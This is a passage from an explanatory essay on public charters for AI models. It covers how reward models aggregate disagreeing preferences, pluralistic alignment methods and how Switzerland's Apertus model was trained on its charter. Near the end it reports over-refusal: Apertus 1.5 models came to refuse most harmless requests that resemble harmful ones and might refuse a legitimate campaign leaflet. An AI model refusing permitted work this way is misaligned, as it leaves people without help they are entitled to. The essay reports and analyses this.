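Before the public can draft anything, someone has to decide who takes part, how they vote and what triggers a revision. The body that could authorise this founding procedure doesn't exist until the procedure has created it. Beltoft and colleagues cite the political theorist Jon Elster on this problem, which national constitutions also face. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, raises the related question of what gives any process the right to bind a private developer.

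In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore replies that respected constitutions also had flawed beginnings. Men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion of women while keeping the constitutions. She proposes a quick worldwide consultation run by AI models, then online discussions between people, then citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. The later stages could amend or replace the earlier text.

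Landemore's comparison shows that a flawed start needn't be fatal, but women in many countries waited generations for the vote. A model begins advising people as soon as it is released, so a first charter needs an early review that gives real power to the people it left out. She also warns that the models summarising everyone's views could push the text towards their own values, so people would need to check the summaries against the original comments.

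A country has an advantage over a company here because it may already have an elected parliament. The parliament could set up the drafting body by law, require a publicly funded laboratory to use the result, and leave the content to residents. That would reduce the risk of officials controlling the model's answers about their own record. The law wouldn't bind a foreign company whose model people use instead.

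Somebody must also interpret the charter. Abiri's earlier *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes "AI courts", public bodies that decide example cases to guide the training of new models. Such a court could take the son's question, publish its answer with reasons and hear objections from families who disagree.

The founders' choices also needn't be permanent. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a developer could agree to be bound by a public decision for a limited period, such as two years. A parliament could apply the same limit to the first charter and its drafting rules, and let a newly drawn group of residents decide whether to renew them.

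## Combining people who disagree into one target

Even a project that consults the public carefully needs a rule for combining the answers of people who disagree. If it trains a reward model on their comparisons, the training method applies such a rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

Suppose a woman asks a model whom to invite to her wedding. Reply A is to invite the whole village, as is customary. Reply B is to invite relatives and close friends, and reply C is to invite only parents and siblings. Of 100 residents, 55 rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others by 55 votes to 45, yet a reward model trained on these residents' choices gives B the highest score.

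### Why the reward model favours B

The formula that reward models use to turn the gap between two rewards into a chance of winning is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that one set of rewards lies behind everyone's choices, so it treats disagreement as noise. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. At the best fit, each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

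$$\sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x - r_y)}} = \sum_{y \neq x} \text{share of people who prefer } x \text{ to } y$$

Here $r_x$ is the reward of reply $x$, and each term on the left is the predicted chance that $x$ beats one other reply. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards rank the replies by their total wins. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. Reply A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45.

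Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled comparisons from people with different preferences produce this ranking. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem.

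In the wedding example, the best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They reproduce the residents' choices badly:

| Choice | Residents who make it | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B's unanimous win over C raises its reward above A's, so the model predicts that B would beat A as well. Further training then widens the gap. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the reward and $k$ sets how strongly training favours replies with high reward. If the three replies start out equally likely, B's share rises to 55% when $k$ is 1 and to 93% when $k$ is 5, where the reply most residents like best appears only 7% of the time.

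One argument for this result is that nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Borda favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, although critics say this rewards blandness.

The result's dependence on C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A wins by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. B gets a higher reward than A only if C makes up more than a tenth of the replies that people compare. A language model usually writes those replies, so a change in how it generates them could reverse the advice even if no resident changed their mind. Near-copies of a reply can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how to measure closeness.

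Data cleaning can also change the winner. Developers often collect several people's choices on each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on these labels ranks replies by how many head-to-head votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins two, B one and C none, so training on the same 100 residents' choices now produces a model that favours A.

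People who understand the Borda count can also manipulate it. If 36 of A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B would drop to 109 points and A would win with 110. A regional project that collects comparisons on a public website should expect organised groups to try this.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

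- It works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a complete, consistent collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why removing C can change the order of A and B. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that, in general, a rule has to weaken this condition to avoid giving some people the power to dictate or veto the result. Many reasonable rules do so, but they can produce different results. In their example with 23 voters, three well-known rules each put a different option first.

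The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a fair target is impossible. It covers every set of rankings people could have, and real disagreements are often simpler. The wedding replies range from a large guest list to a small one, and everyone likes a reply less the further it is from their favourite. With preferences like these, and an odd number of voters to avoid ties, majority votes produce a consistent ranking. The theorem also assumes that people only rank the options. If they could say how much each option matters to them, on a scale that means the same for everyone, a rule could use that information too. A model that gives different people different answers doesn't need one collective ranking.

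Reward models have a further problem, which doesn't come from Arrow's theorem. All 100 residents prefer B to C, and a model that can score each reply separately will score B higher. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one reply's score also changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a reward model adds up fixed features with learned weights, standard training can make it score a reply above one that everyone prefers. Training on majority labels doesn't prevent this.

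A charter can run into the same problem if each of its principles acts as a voter. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a reply can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. They found that some more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can also fail this way. Comparisons that appear most often or involve the largest differences in features have the most influence on the fit, so the reward model can contradict a unanimous comparison that has little influence.

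Both papers use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. To fix the problem, Ge and colleagues designed a rule that follows both unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking the reward model can represent. Among the rankings that follow unanimous preferences, it puts the reply with the most head-to-head wins as high as possible, then does the same for the next reply. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that broke these two requirements less often than Bradley–Terry training, but its designers are still looking for an efficient version for large sets of replies. Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the usual training and change the data. In an idealised setting where comparisons cover all directions evenly, reward models that add up weighted features once again follow unanimous preferences.

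### How much satisfaction training can lose

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Two villages could both have the rankings in the wedding example but differ in how satisfied people would be with each option, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, the 55 would be nearly as happy with B (0.9) as with A (1), but the 45 would hate A (0) and love B (1). Average satisfaction would be 0.945 with B and 0.55 with A. In the second, the 55 care a great deal about inviting everyone (1 for A, 0.1 for B), while the 45 hardly mind (0.9 for A, 1 for B). The average would be 0.955 with A and 0.505 with B.

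If people always choose the reply they prefer, both villages produce identical data. A pooled reward model picks B in both, which gives the second village about 53% of the satisfaction it could have had. Majority voting picks A in both and gives the first village about 58%. The loss also falls on particular people, a point *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes in general terms. In the second village, if B is chosen over A, each of the 55 people loses 0.9 and each of the others gains only 0.1.

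Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most students but could leave poorer ones unaware that they can afford college. A ministry's chatbot could likewise learn to mention a disability benefit too rarely.

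In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large such losses can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method delivers. They assume that people sometimes choose the reply they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small, so choices give some information about how strongly people feel. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the reply they prefer. When $\beta$ is 5, someone picks a reply worth 1 to them over a reply worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks the better of two replies only 0.1 apart about 62% of the time.

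If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so even the best method might deliver only 40% of the achievable satisfaction. In the proof, a small minority badly needs one reply, and the majority slightly prefers each of the others to it. With the right group sizes, every head-to-head vote is a tie, so it is impossible to identify the reply the minority needs from any number of these votes.

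Standard training can do much worse, because it also keeps the model close to its starting point. If most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never writes, the reward model will fit those comparisons well but may misjudge the replies that the model does write and has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. This is a worst case, but it is a good reason for a project to have people compare replies that the finished model is likely to produce.

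One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee for the population's average satisfaction. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, rather than giving each reply a score. It usually does this by having the model compete against versions of itself. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the mix would include all three. But a good guarantee for average satisfaction may not protect a large minority. In the wedding example, the method always gives reply A, which is the last choice of the 45.

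Better data can help more than a better formula. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons from each person can reveal the different types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences work. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that, without such assumptions, people need to rank at least three replies. A project should therefore ask for some full rankings and record which answers came from the same person, as the PRISM dataset does, because it can't recover those links after pooling the answers anonymously.

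### Choosing one answer by a different rule

A project that wants a single answer can also choose its rule openly. Majority voting, which selects A, is easy to explain and fits the way many countries settle public questions. But if the same 55 people win every vote, the other 45 have no influence on the model.

Averaging works better for quantities than for values. If half the residents rate the importance of wedding customs at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5, a rating nobody gave. Someone building the model could easily mistake these residents for moderates. A middle answer might still be an acceptable compromise on a guest list, but the builder would have to ask residents whether they would accept it.

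#### Protecting the worst-off group

Another rule judges each reply by how well it serves the group that it serves worst. Reply A is the last choice of the 45, and C is the last choice of the 55, so the rule selects B. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a training method that learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. Other methods reduce the largest error in predicting any group's choices, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that the replies will satisfy the group.

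These methods need enough data from every group and rewards that are comparable across groups. A small group can also change the result. If two more residents ranked the replies C, A, B, every reply would be some group's last choice. To choose between them, the project would have to measure how much each group minded getting its last choice, or decide that two people are too few to count as a group.

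Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a method for developers who don't know which group each person belongs to. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the developer trains on the low end of the range. Here A would have a wide range and B a narrower one. They tested the method on data in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, the reward model originally scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13% and lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

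#### Multiplying agreement across groups

Polis, the voting tool in Anthropic's public charter experiment, scores statements by group-aware consensus. It sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, then multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement, after adjusting the rates slightly for groups with few votes. If 90% of one group and 30% of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 65% of each group supports scores 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 and ranks higher. If the first group contains 80% of the participants, a simple count would put the divisive statement ahead, with 78% support against 65%.

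The group-aware score ignores group size, so it stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it gives the small group something close to a veto. The result depends on what counts as agreement. If the wedding residents approve of their top two replies, B has support in both groups and wins easily. If they approve only of their favourite, no reply has support in both groups. Polis may also miss a disagreement that doesn't match its groups. If husbands and wives are spread evenly across the groups, a proposal that most wives reject could still score well.

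#### Requiring two majorities

A double majority requires most people and most regions to agree. Switzerland uses this rule for constitutional amendments. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported a proposal on corporate responsibility, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. Suppose the wedding residents live in five regions of 20 people each, and reply A has 20, 20, 5, 5 and 5 supporters in those regions. A then beats B by 55 to 45 overall but wins only two regions, so neither reply passes.

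If a Swiss amendment fails, the existing constitution stays in force, but if a proposed rule for a model fails, the model keeps whatever it learned from earlier training, which may be a foreign company's values. A double majority therefore needs an agreed default, such as telling the model to give no recommendation. It also suits charter provisions better than individual replies, because a region cannot vote on every reply.

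The table compares the results.

| Rule | Wedding advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 55 people prefer it to each alternative |
| Pooled reward model | B | It has the most Borda points |
| Worst-off group | B | Neither group ranks it last |
| Group-aware consensus | B | Both groups approve, if people approve of their top two |
| Double majority | None | A wins most people and B wins most regions |

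B does well because it is a compromise everyone can accept. Some questions have no such answer. For example, a model that told a wife she needs her husband's permission for some jobs but not others would still be giving him control over her work. For these questions, a project should consider whom each answer would harm before it looks for a compromise.

### Giving more than one answer

A model doesn't always have to choose a single answer when people disagree. Peter and Devlin argue that a lack of consensus isn't a failure developers need to correct. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three alternatives: presenting the range of reasonable views, matching the population's distribution of views, or steering towards a particular group's view.

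#### Presenting the reasonable range

Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if a significant part of the population would agree with it, or if the evidence supports it without settling the matter. The model would explain the case for inviting the village and the case for inviting only relatives and friends. It is less clear whether the model should include C, which many people accept but nobody likes best. If the threshold for agreement is too low, the model may present a fringe view as an equal alternative. Stating how much support each view has would help prevent this.

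Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to answer this way. Each training question came with at least five reference views. An answer earned more reward for covering a larger share of these views and for having a larger share of distinct points, plus a small bonus for following a set format. If the reference views were A, B and C, an answer that gave A and two versions of B would score two-thirds for both coverage and distinctness.

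A model with 3 billion parameters scored 16.6 on an automatic coverage test before this training, 27.2 when the researchers asked it for several views, and 46.7 after training. Even then, it missed much of the range of views. An alternative is to run a separate model for each community and have another model summarise their replies, but this makes every answer slower and more expensive. Training avoids this but needs reference views for every question. Fu and colleagues used views that a language model had written and people had reviewed. A regional project that reused them would adopt someone else's idea of what is reasonable, so it should collect its own.

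#### Matching the distribution

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. It would recommend A in 55% of conversations and B in 45%. This is useful for testing a survey or simulating public opinion, but it produces strange advice. Two sisters who asked the same question could get different answers by chance, and a harmful opinion held by a tenth of the population would appear in a tenth of conversations. Sorensen and colleagues suggest screening out unreasonable answers first, but that again requires deciding what is reasonable. They also found initial evidence that standard post-training makes models' answers less representative of the spread of opinion.

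Developers can train on the shares in national surveys or use several reward models together. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. In the wedding example, two models are enough. One, weighted 55%, ranks the replies A, B, C, and the other, weighted 45%, ranks them B, C, A. Together they exactly reproduce all three of the residents' choices, which the single Bradley–Terry model couldn't do. The developer has to train and maintain more models, but can sample from them, show the user several answers, or choose the one that fits the user.

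#### Steering by group

A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. Given each user's group, it could give everyone their favourite reply, whereas a model that always gave A would satisfy only 55% of users. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for training steerable models, including personalised reward models and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group from a small amount of data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices, without assigning them to a group.

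People usually belong to several groups, such as a region, a faith and a generation, and a separate model for every combination would soon run short of data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a single model that learns from one comparison per person, takes all of a user's groups into account and has a satisfaction guarantee for each group. They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees. On average, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best fixed choice for that group could have given it (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28). Coffee is a much easier subject than family duty, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't affect anyone else.

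The method requires knowing which group each person belongs to, both during training and whenever they use the model, and users may not want to tell a ministry their religion. A project would also need roughly 100 times as many participants to get the same guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population, unless it deliberately recruited more people from that group.

Steering can also reduce people to stereotypes. The woman planning her wedding may come from a village where nearly everyone favours a large one, and may be asking because she doesn't. Letting her say which perspective she wants would be better than inferring it from her address. Even then, her father can ask the same model and get a different answer, and the family still has to agree on a guest list.

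## From a written charter to a training signal

To train a model toward a charter, a project has to turn the charter's sentences into numbers that a training program can use. The team behind Apertus, Switzerland's public model, published nearly every step of this work. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

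Suppose a woman in a Swiss village asks the model for a leaflet urging her neighbours to vote against a new asylum centre. Campaign leaflets are an ordinary part of Swiss democracy, but this one could easily repeat stereotypes about refugees.

### The charter and its survey

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism, multilingualism and consensus-building to write the charter. The charter is just over two pages long, with 11 articles and 68 numbered clauses.

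Much of the charter would suit a chatbot anywhere. Under Article 1, the model should give helpful, harmless and honest answers, and under Article 11 it should say that it is an AI. Article 7, on collective decisions, is more recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones, and "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Some Swiss people could fairly object that preferring gradual change takes a political side. In 1989, for example, about 36% of Swiss voters supported abolishing the army, an abrupt shift by most standards.

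The leaflet brings several clauses into conflict. The model should help users solve their problems (clause 1.4) and avoid paternalism (clause 8.1), but clause 7.4 calls for neutral information, with facts kept separate from advocacy. Article 5 requires the model to admit such conflicts, choose the least invasive option and explain the compromise. It doesn't specify whether helping a campaigner matters more than staying neutral.

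After drafting the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through Prolific and a university laboratory. Respondents read each article in full and said how far chatbots should follow it. They report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for Article 6, which prohibits the model from giving licensed professional advice.

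These figures are slightly inconsistent, though agreement was very high either way. The rates for the 11 articles average 96.4%, and the percentages behind them fit about 185 respondents better than 163. About 88% of respondents passed an attention check, and 163 is 88% of 185, so the article-by-article results may include people who failed it.

Approval was also easy to give. Few people want a chatbot to be inaccurate or disrespectful. Each article combines between three and nine clauses, so someone who disliked the preference for gradual change could still approve of Article 7 as a whole. As in Anthropic's public charter experiment, nobody had to choose between principles. Two residents who agree with all 11 articles could still disagree about the leaflet if one thinks campaigning is the woman's right and the other thinks a public model shouldn't write propaganda.

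Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the results give them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The values may well be shared, but the survey can't show that they are particularly Swiss, because it had no comparison group in another country.

A second task asked people to rank the articles by importance, which came closer to addressing conflicts between them. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin, and human agency and preventing harm also ranked highly. Collective decision-making, the most Swiss article, was among the lowest. The ranking could have guided the model when principles conflict, but the instructions for the model judge contain only the charter. A more useful survey would have shown residents two versions of the leaflet and asked which one the model should write.

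### Sorting the questions

The team applied the charter only to questions whose answers depend on a person's ideology. They left other questions, such as those about mathematics or programming, to an existing reward model because they thought people mostly agree on what makes a good answer to them.

To separate the two kinds, they had Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rate each question's ideological sensitivity from 0 to 3. The instructions included examples, such as the capital of France for a 0 and whether parents may withdraw their children from certain lessons for a 3. The team then added questions from two other collections, including PRISM's conversations about values and controversies, which brought the totals to 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 others.

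The classifier agreed with 73% of 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities. Any two volunteers gave the same label only 66% of the time, so no classifier could have matched them all. The 73% figure doesn't show which kind of mistake was more common. If 27% of the test questions were controversial, a classifier that labelled every question uncontroversial would be right just as often.

Misclassifying a programming question as controversial should do little harm, because the judge scores its answers against the charter, which includes accuracy and clarity anyway. But if the leaflet request is misclassified as ordinary, the charter has no influence on its score. The existing reward model, trained on 26 million general comparisons, scores it instead. Developers worried about this could send every doubtful question to the charter judge, though that would take more computation.

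### Finding answers to score

Five open models, two of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote candidate answers. For the controversial questions, the team told them to answer in character. Most of the characters came from a public collection of 200,000 descriptions, and one was based on the charter. Apertus, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, added ten answers to each question.

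The characters probably added variety, since a retired border guard and a refugee lawyer would write very different leaflets. Even so, the models may have missed some good answers. Before a federal vote, Swiss voters receive an official booklet that sets out the arguments for and against. A reply modelled on that booklet might suit Article 7 better than any leaflet, but if none of the models wrote one, the judge couldn't choose it.

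### Scoring answers against the charter

Qwen3-32B was also the judge. It read the whole charter, a question and one answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The team didn't simply take the number the judge was most likely to give. They averaged all nine numbers, weighting each by its probability:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

Here $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge would answer $k$. If the judge gives a 60% chance to 7, a 30% chance to 8 and a 10% chance to 3, the score is 6.9. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them.

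The team numbered the clauses so that the judge could base its ratings on the text. But they also told it to reply with only a number and not to think or explain, so nobody can see which clauses affected a rating. A persuasive leaflet might score 8 because it helps the user or 4 because it isn't neutral. The charter leaves that conflict open, and the judge resolves it without giving a reason.

To test the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in steps, each introducing an obvious fault such as a wrong date, a contradiction, a missing section or a spelling mistake. They then checked whether the judge's scores fell with each step. A judge that passes can tell careful work from careless work, but the test gives little evidence of whether it can recognise a breach of neutrality in a well-written leaflet, which is the kind of judgment the charter was for.

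The same model had therefore sorted the questions, written some of the answers, made the test material and scored the results. If it makes errors on certain topics, they could affect every step. A foreign model may also apply a different standard of neutrality than a Swiss reader would. Switzerland has one of Europe's largest Tibetan communities, for example, and a model from a Chinese company might rate a petition about Tibet as more partisan than most Swiss people would. The team could check this by having a few hundred residents score the same answers against the charter.

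### From scores to a changed model

The next step is to make high-scoring answers more likely. Apertus used a method from EPFL that Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, call QRPO. It adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

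- $x$ is a question and $y$ is an answer to it. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the questions and answers used in training.
- $R_q$ is the quantile reward, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher than this one. An answer that beats or equals nine of the ten has a quantile reward of 0.9.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model would have written this answer before this stage of training, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability now. When training starts they are equal, so the last term is zero.
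- $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes.
- $Z$ is a constant that keeps the probabilities of all possible answers adding up to 1.

QRPO aims for the same multiplication by $e^{kr}$ as in the wedding example, with $1/\beta$ in place of $k$ and the quantile reward in place of $r$. The loss is zero when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{R_q/\beta}}{Z}$$

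$Z$ is normally very hard to calculate, because it depends on every answer the model could give. If rewards followed a bell curve and $\beta$ were 0.1, a reasonable estimate would need about $10^{40}$ sample answers. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this by using ranks. Whatever the original scores look like, the ranks of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then

$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

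For Apertus, the team set the penalty to 5 and divided it by the length of the answer in tokens, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.895. Training should make answers with a quantile reward above this more likely and those below it less likely.

| Quantile reward | Reward minus 0.895 | Target probability, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.395 | About 1/520,000 |
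| 0.8 | −0.095 | 0.04 times |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.2 times |
| 1.0 | 0.105 | 33 times |

So a leaflet in the middle of the ranking should almost disappear, one at the 90th percentile should hardly change, and one at the top should become 33 times as likely. These figures apply to whole answers. A 167-token answer has a penalty of 0.03, and it becomes 33 times as likely if each token becomes about 2% more likely. The figures are targets, and the team used small training steps, so the finished model may move only part of the way toward them.

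The reward at this stage depends only on rank, so it loses the judge's assessment of each answer's absolute quality. If all ten leaflets contain stereotypes, the mildest still gets a reward of 1.0 and training reinforces it, while if all ten are excellent, training still discourages the fifth best. An answer from Llama or Qwen that beats all ten also gets 1.0, whether it is slightly or far better.

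Ten answers are also a small sample. The best of ten will on average be at about the 91st percentile of all the answers the model might write, and the formula would make an answer there only 1.6 times as likely as before. If that answer is treated as the best possible one, the target becomes 33 times as likely. Matrenok and colleagues found that using more reference answers improved results, but each one takes computing time to write and score.

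### Other ways the charter reaches the model

Before this scoring, the team included 226 questions and answers about the charter's principles in the fine-tuning data. They made up about one in every 18,500 examples, so their influence was probably small.

A shortened version of the charter also appears in the standing instructions that the team recommends for running Apertus as a chatbot. These add Swiss elements such as an emphasis on consensus and federalism and the Swiss spelling of German. But anyone can download Apertus and leave the instructions out, and a company in Kenya might see no reason to keep the lines about federalism. Its users would then get only what the model had learned in training. Asking for the leaflet with and without the instructions would show how much the model had learned.

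### What Apertus 1.5 changed

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, follows the charter more closely than before, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which runs Apertus for international users. Public AI also notes that the Swiss AI Charter is now called the Apertus Charter, a name that suits a model used in many countries. The text has probably changed little, since it still has 11 sections and the technical report for Apertus 1.5 cites the 2025 report as the charter's source.

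That technical report, by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describes a different way of training on the charter. The new method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), replaces the judge's score with written advice:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A judge, now Qwen3.6-27B, reads the question, the answer and the charter, and writes a sentence or two of advice on how to follow the charter better.
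3. A frozen copy of the model reads the question and the advice, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the same answer.
4. Training moves the model toward those probabilities without showing it the advice.

Suppose the leaflet includes the claim that asylum seekers bring crime, and the judge advises replacing it with facts about the centre's size and cost. Given that advice, the frozen copy becomes much less likely to write the words about crime, but its probabilities for the rest of the leaflet may change little. Training can then correct that one sentence, whereas QRPO could only make the whole answer more or less likely. The advice also doesn't depend on how other answers rank, so the best of ten bad leaflets no longer gets the maximum score.

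The judge, Qwen, is still a foreign model. Xu and colleagues also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers, which made it follow the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4% for Qwen's advice. But this lowered mathematics results by about 3%, so they chose Qwen. A team that cares more about local values than about mathematics could reasonably choose self-criticism instead.

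The questions are also narrower. This stage used 8,354 safety questions from a public dataset, compared with 72,698 controversial questions in the first version. The team also tried PRISM's questions, but the safety questions gave better results. A model trained this way may learn more about refusing dangerous requests than about helping people campaign fairly.

The report gives a charter score, out of 100, after each stage of post-training:

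| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Practice on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| Training on preferences for better answers | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Charter advice | 66.7 | Not in the release |

The biggest gains came from a stage that didn't use the charter. For the smaller model, a judge rated answers only on helpfulness, yet the charter score rose by 22.5 points, more than twice the gain from the charter advice. In the larger model, practice on checkable tasks alone added 9.2 points. The charter asks for clear, accurate and complete answers, and a generally better model gives more of them. A rising score therefore doesn't show that the model has become better at consensus or neutrality. Scoring each article separately would show whether it has.

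The team left the charter stage out of the larger model because the model got worse at mathematics in early trials. After the release, they traced the problem to a mismatch in how two stages split text into tokens. With that fixed, the charter stage raised the charter score modestly, by 2.4%. Public AI's main chat site runs a version of the larger model whose only direct training on the charter was a handful of fine-tuning examples.

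Both models also became far more likely to refuse. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% at the end, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%, though some of the test requests do deserve a refusal. Most of the increase came from the preference stage. Refusals rose even though Xu and colleagues had told the charter judge that the model shouldn't learn to refuse too much. A model this cautious might well refuse to write the leaflet, which would be hard to reconcile with the charter's clause against paternalism.

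### A charter for an organisation

In Apertus, one way to build a sovereign model, national institutions control everything from the first training text to the charter. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) use "sovereign" in *Thomson* for any organisation that can build, run and govern its own AI. Their employer, the information company Thomson Reuters, wanted a model for legal, tax and news work. They describe aligning models with custom charters that reflect an institution's values rather than a nation's.

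They also started from post-trained Qwen models. With Imperial College London, they made the full Thomson model and a version called Snowdon, whose values they had changed. The final training run for the larger Thomson model cost less than \$450,000, although the whole programme cost about \$40 million. A country without a supercomputer could more easily afford this approach than training a model from scratch. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no control over the original model's training data.

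On their test of political neutrality, the original large Qwen model scored 51.5%, Snowdon 85.3% and Thomson 97.3%. So later training can change at least some of the values a finished model shows. Qwen's low score is also a reason to check the judging of Apertus, since its judges were Qwen models too. They were different versions, though, and a model that gives one-sided answers might still judge other models' answers fairly.

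Changing the values may also have weakened other behaviour. The large Snowdon model's robustness score was 42.2%, down from 66.7% for the original, and its score under adversarial testing was 78.8%, down from 95.9%. The small version lost less than two points on either measure, so large losses aren't inevitable. A regional project that adapts a foreign model this way should then repeat the original model's safety tests in the languages its users speak.

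## From survey answers to training data and prompts

A training program can use the numbers from a survey more easily than it can use a charter. But a survey records what people think, and a chatbot has to give advice. To get advice that reflects survey answers, developers have tried writing training examples based on the values people endorse, training a model to reproduce the share of people who chose each answer, and naming a country in the prompt without retraining the model.

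Suppose a clerk in a Sri Lankan land office sees his supervisor take a bribe, and asks a model what he should do.

### Writing examples around endorsed values

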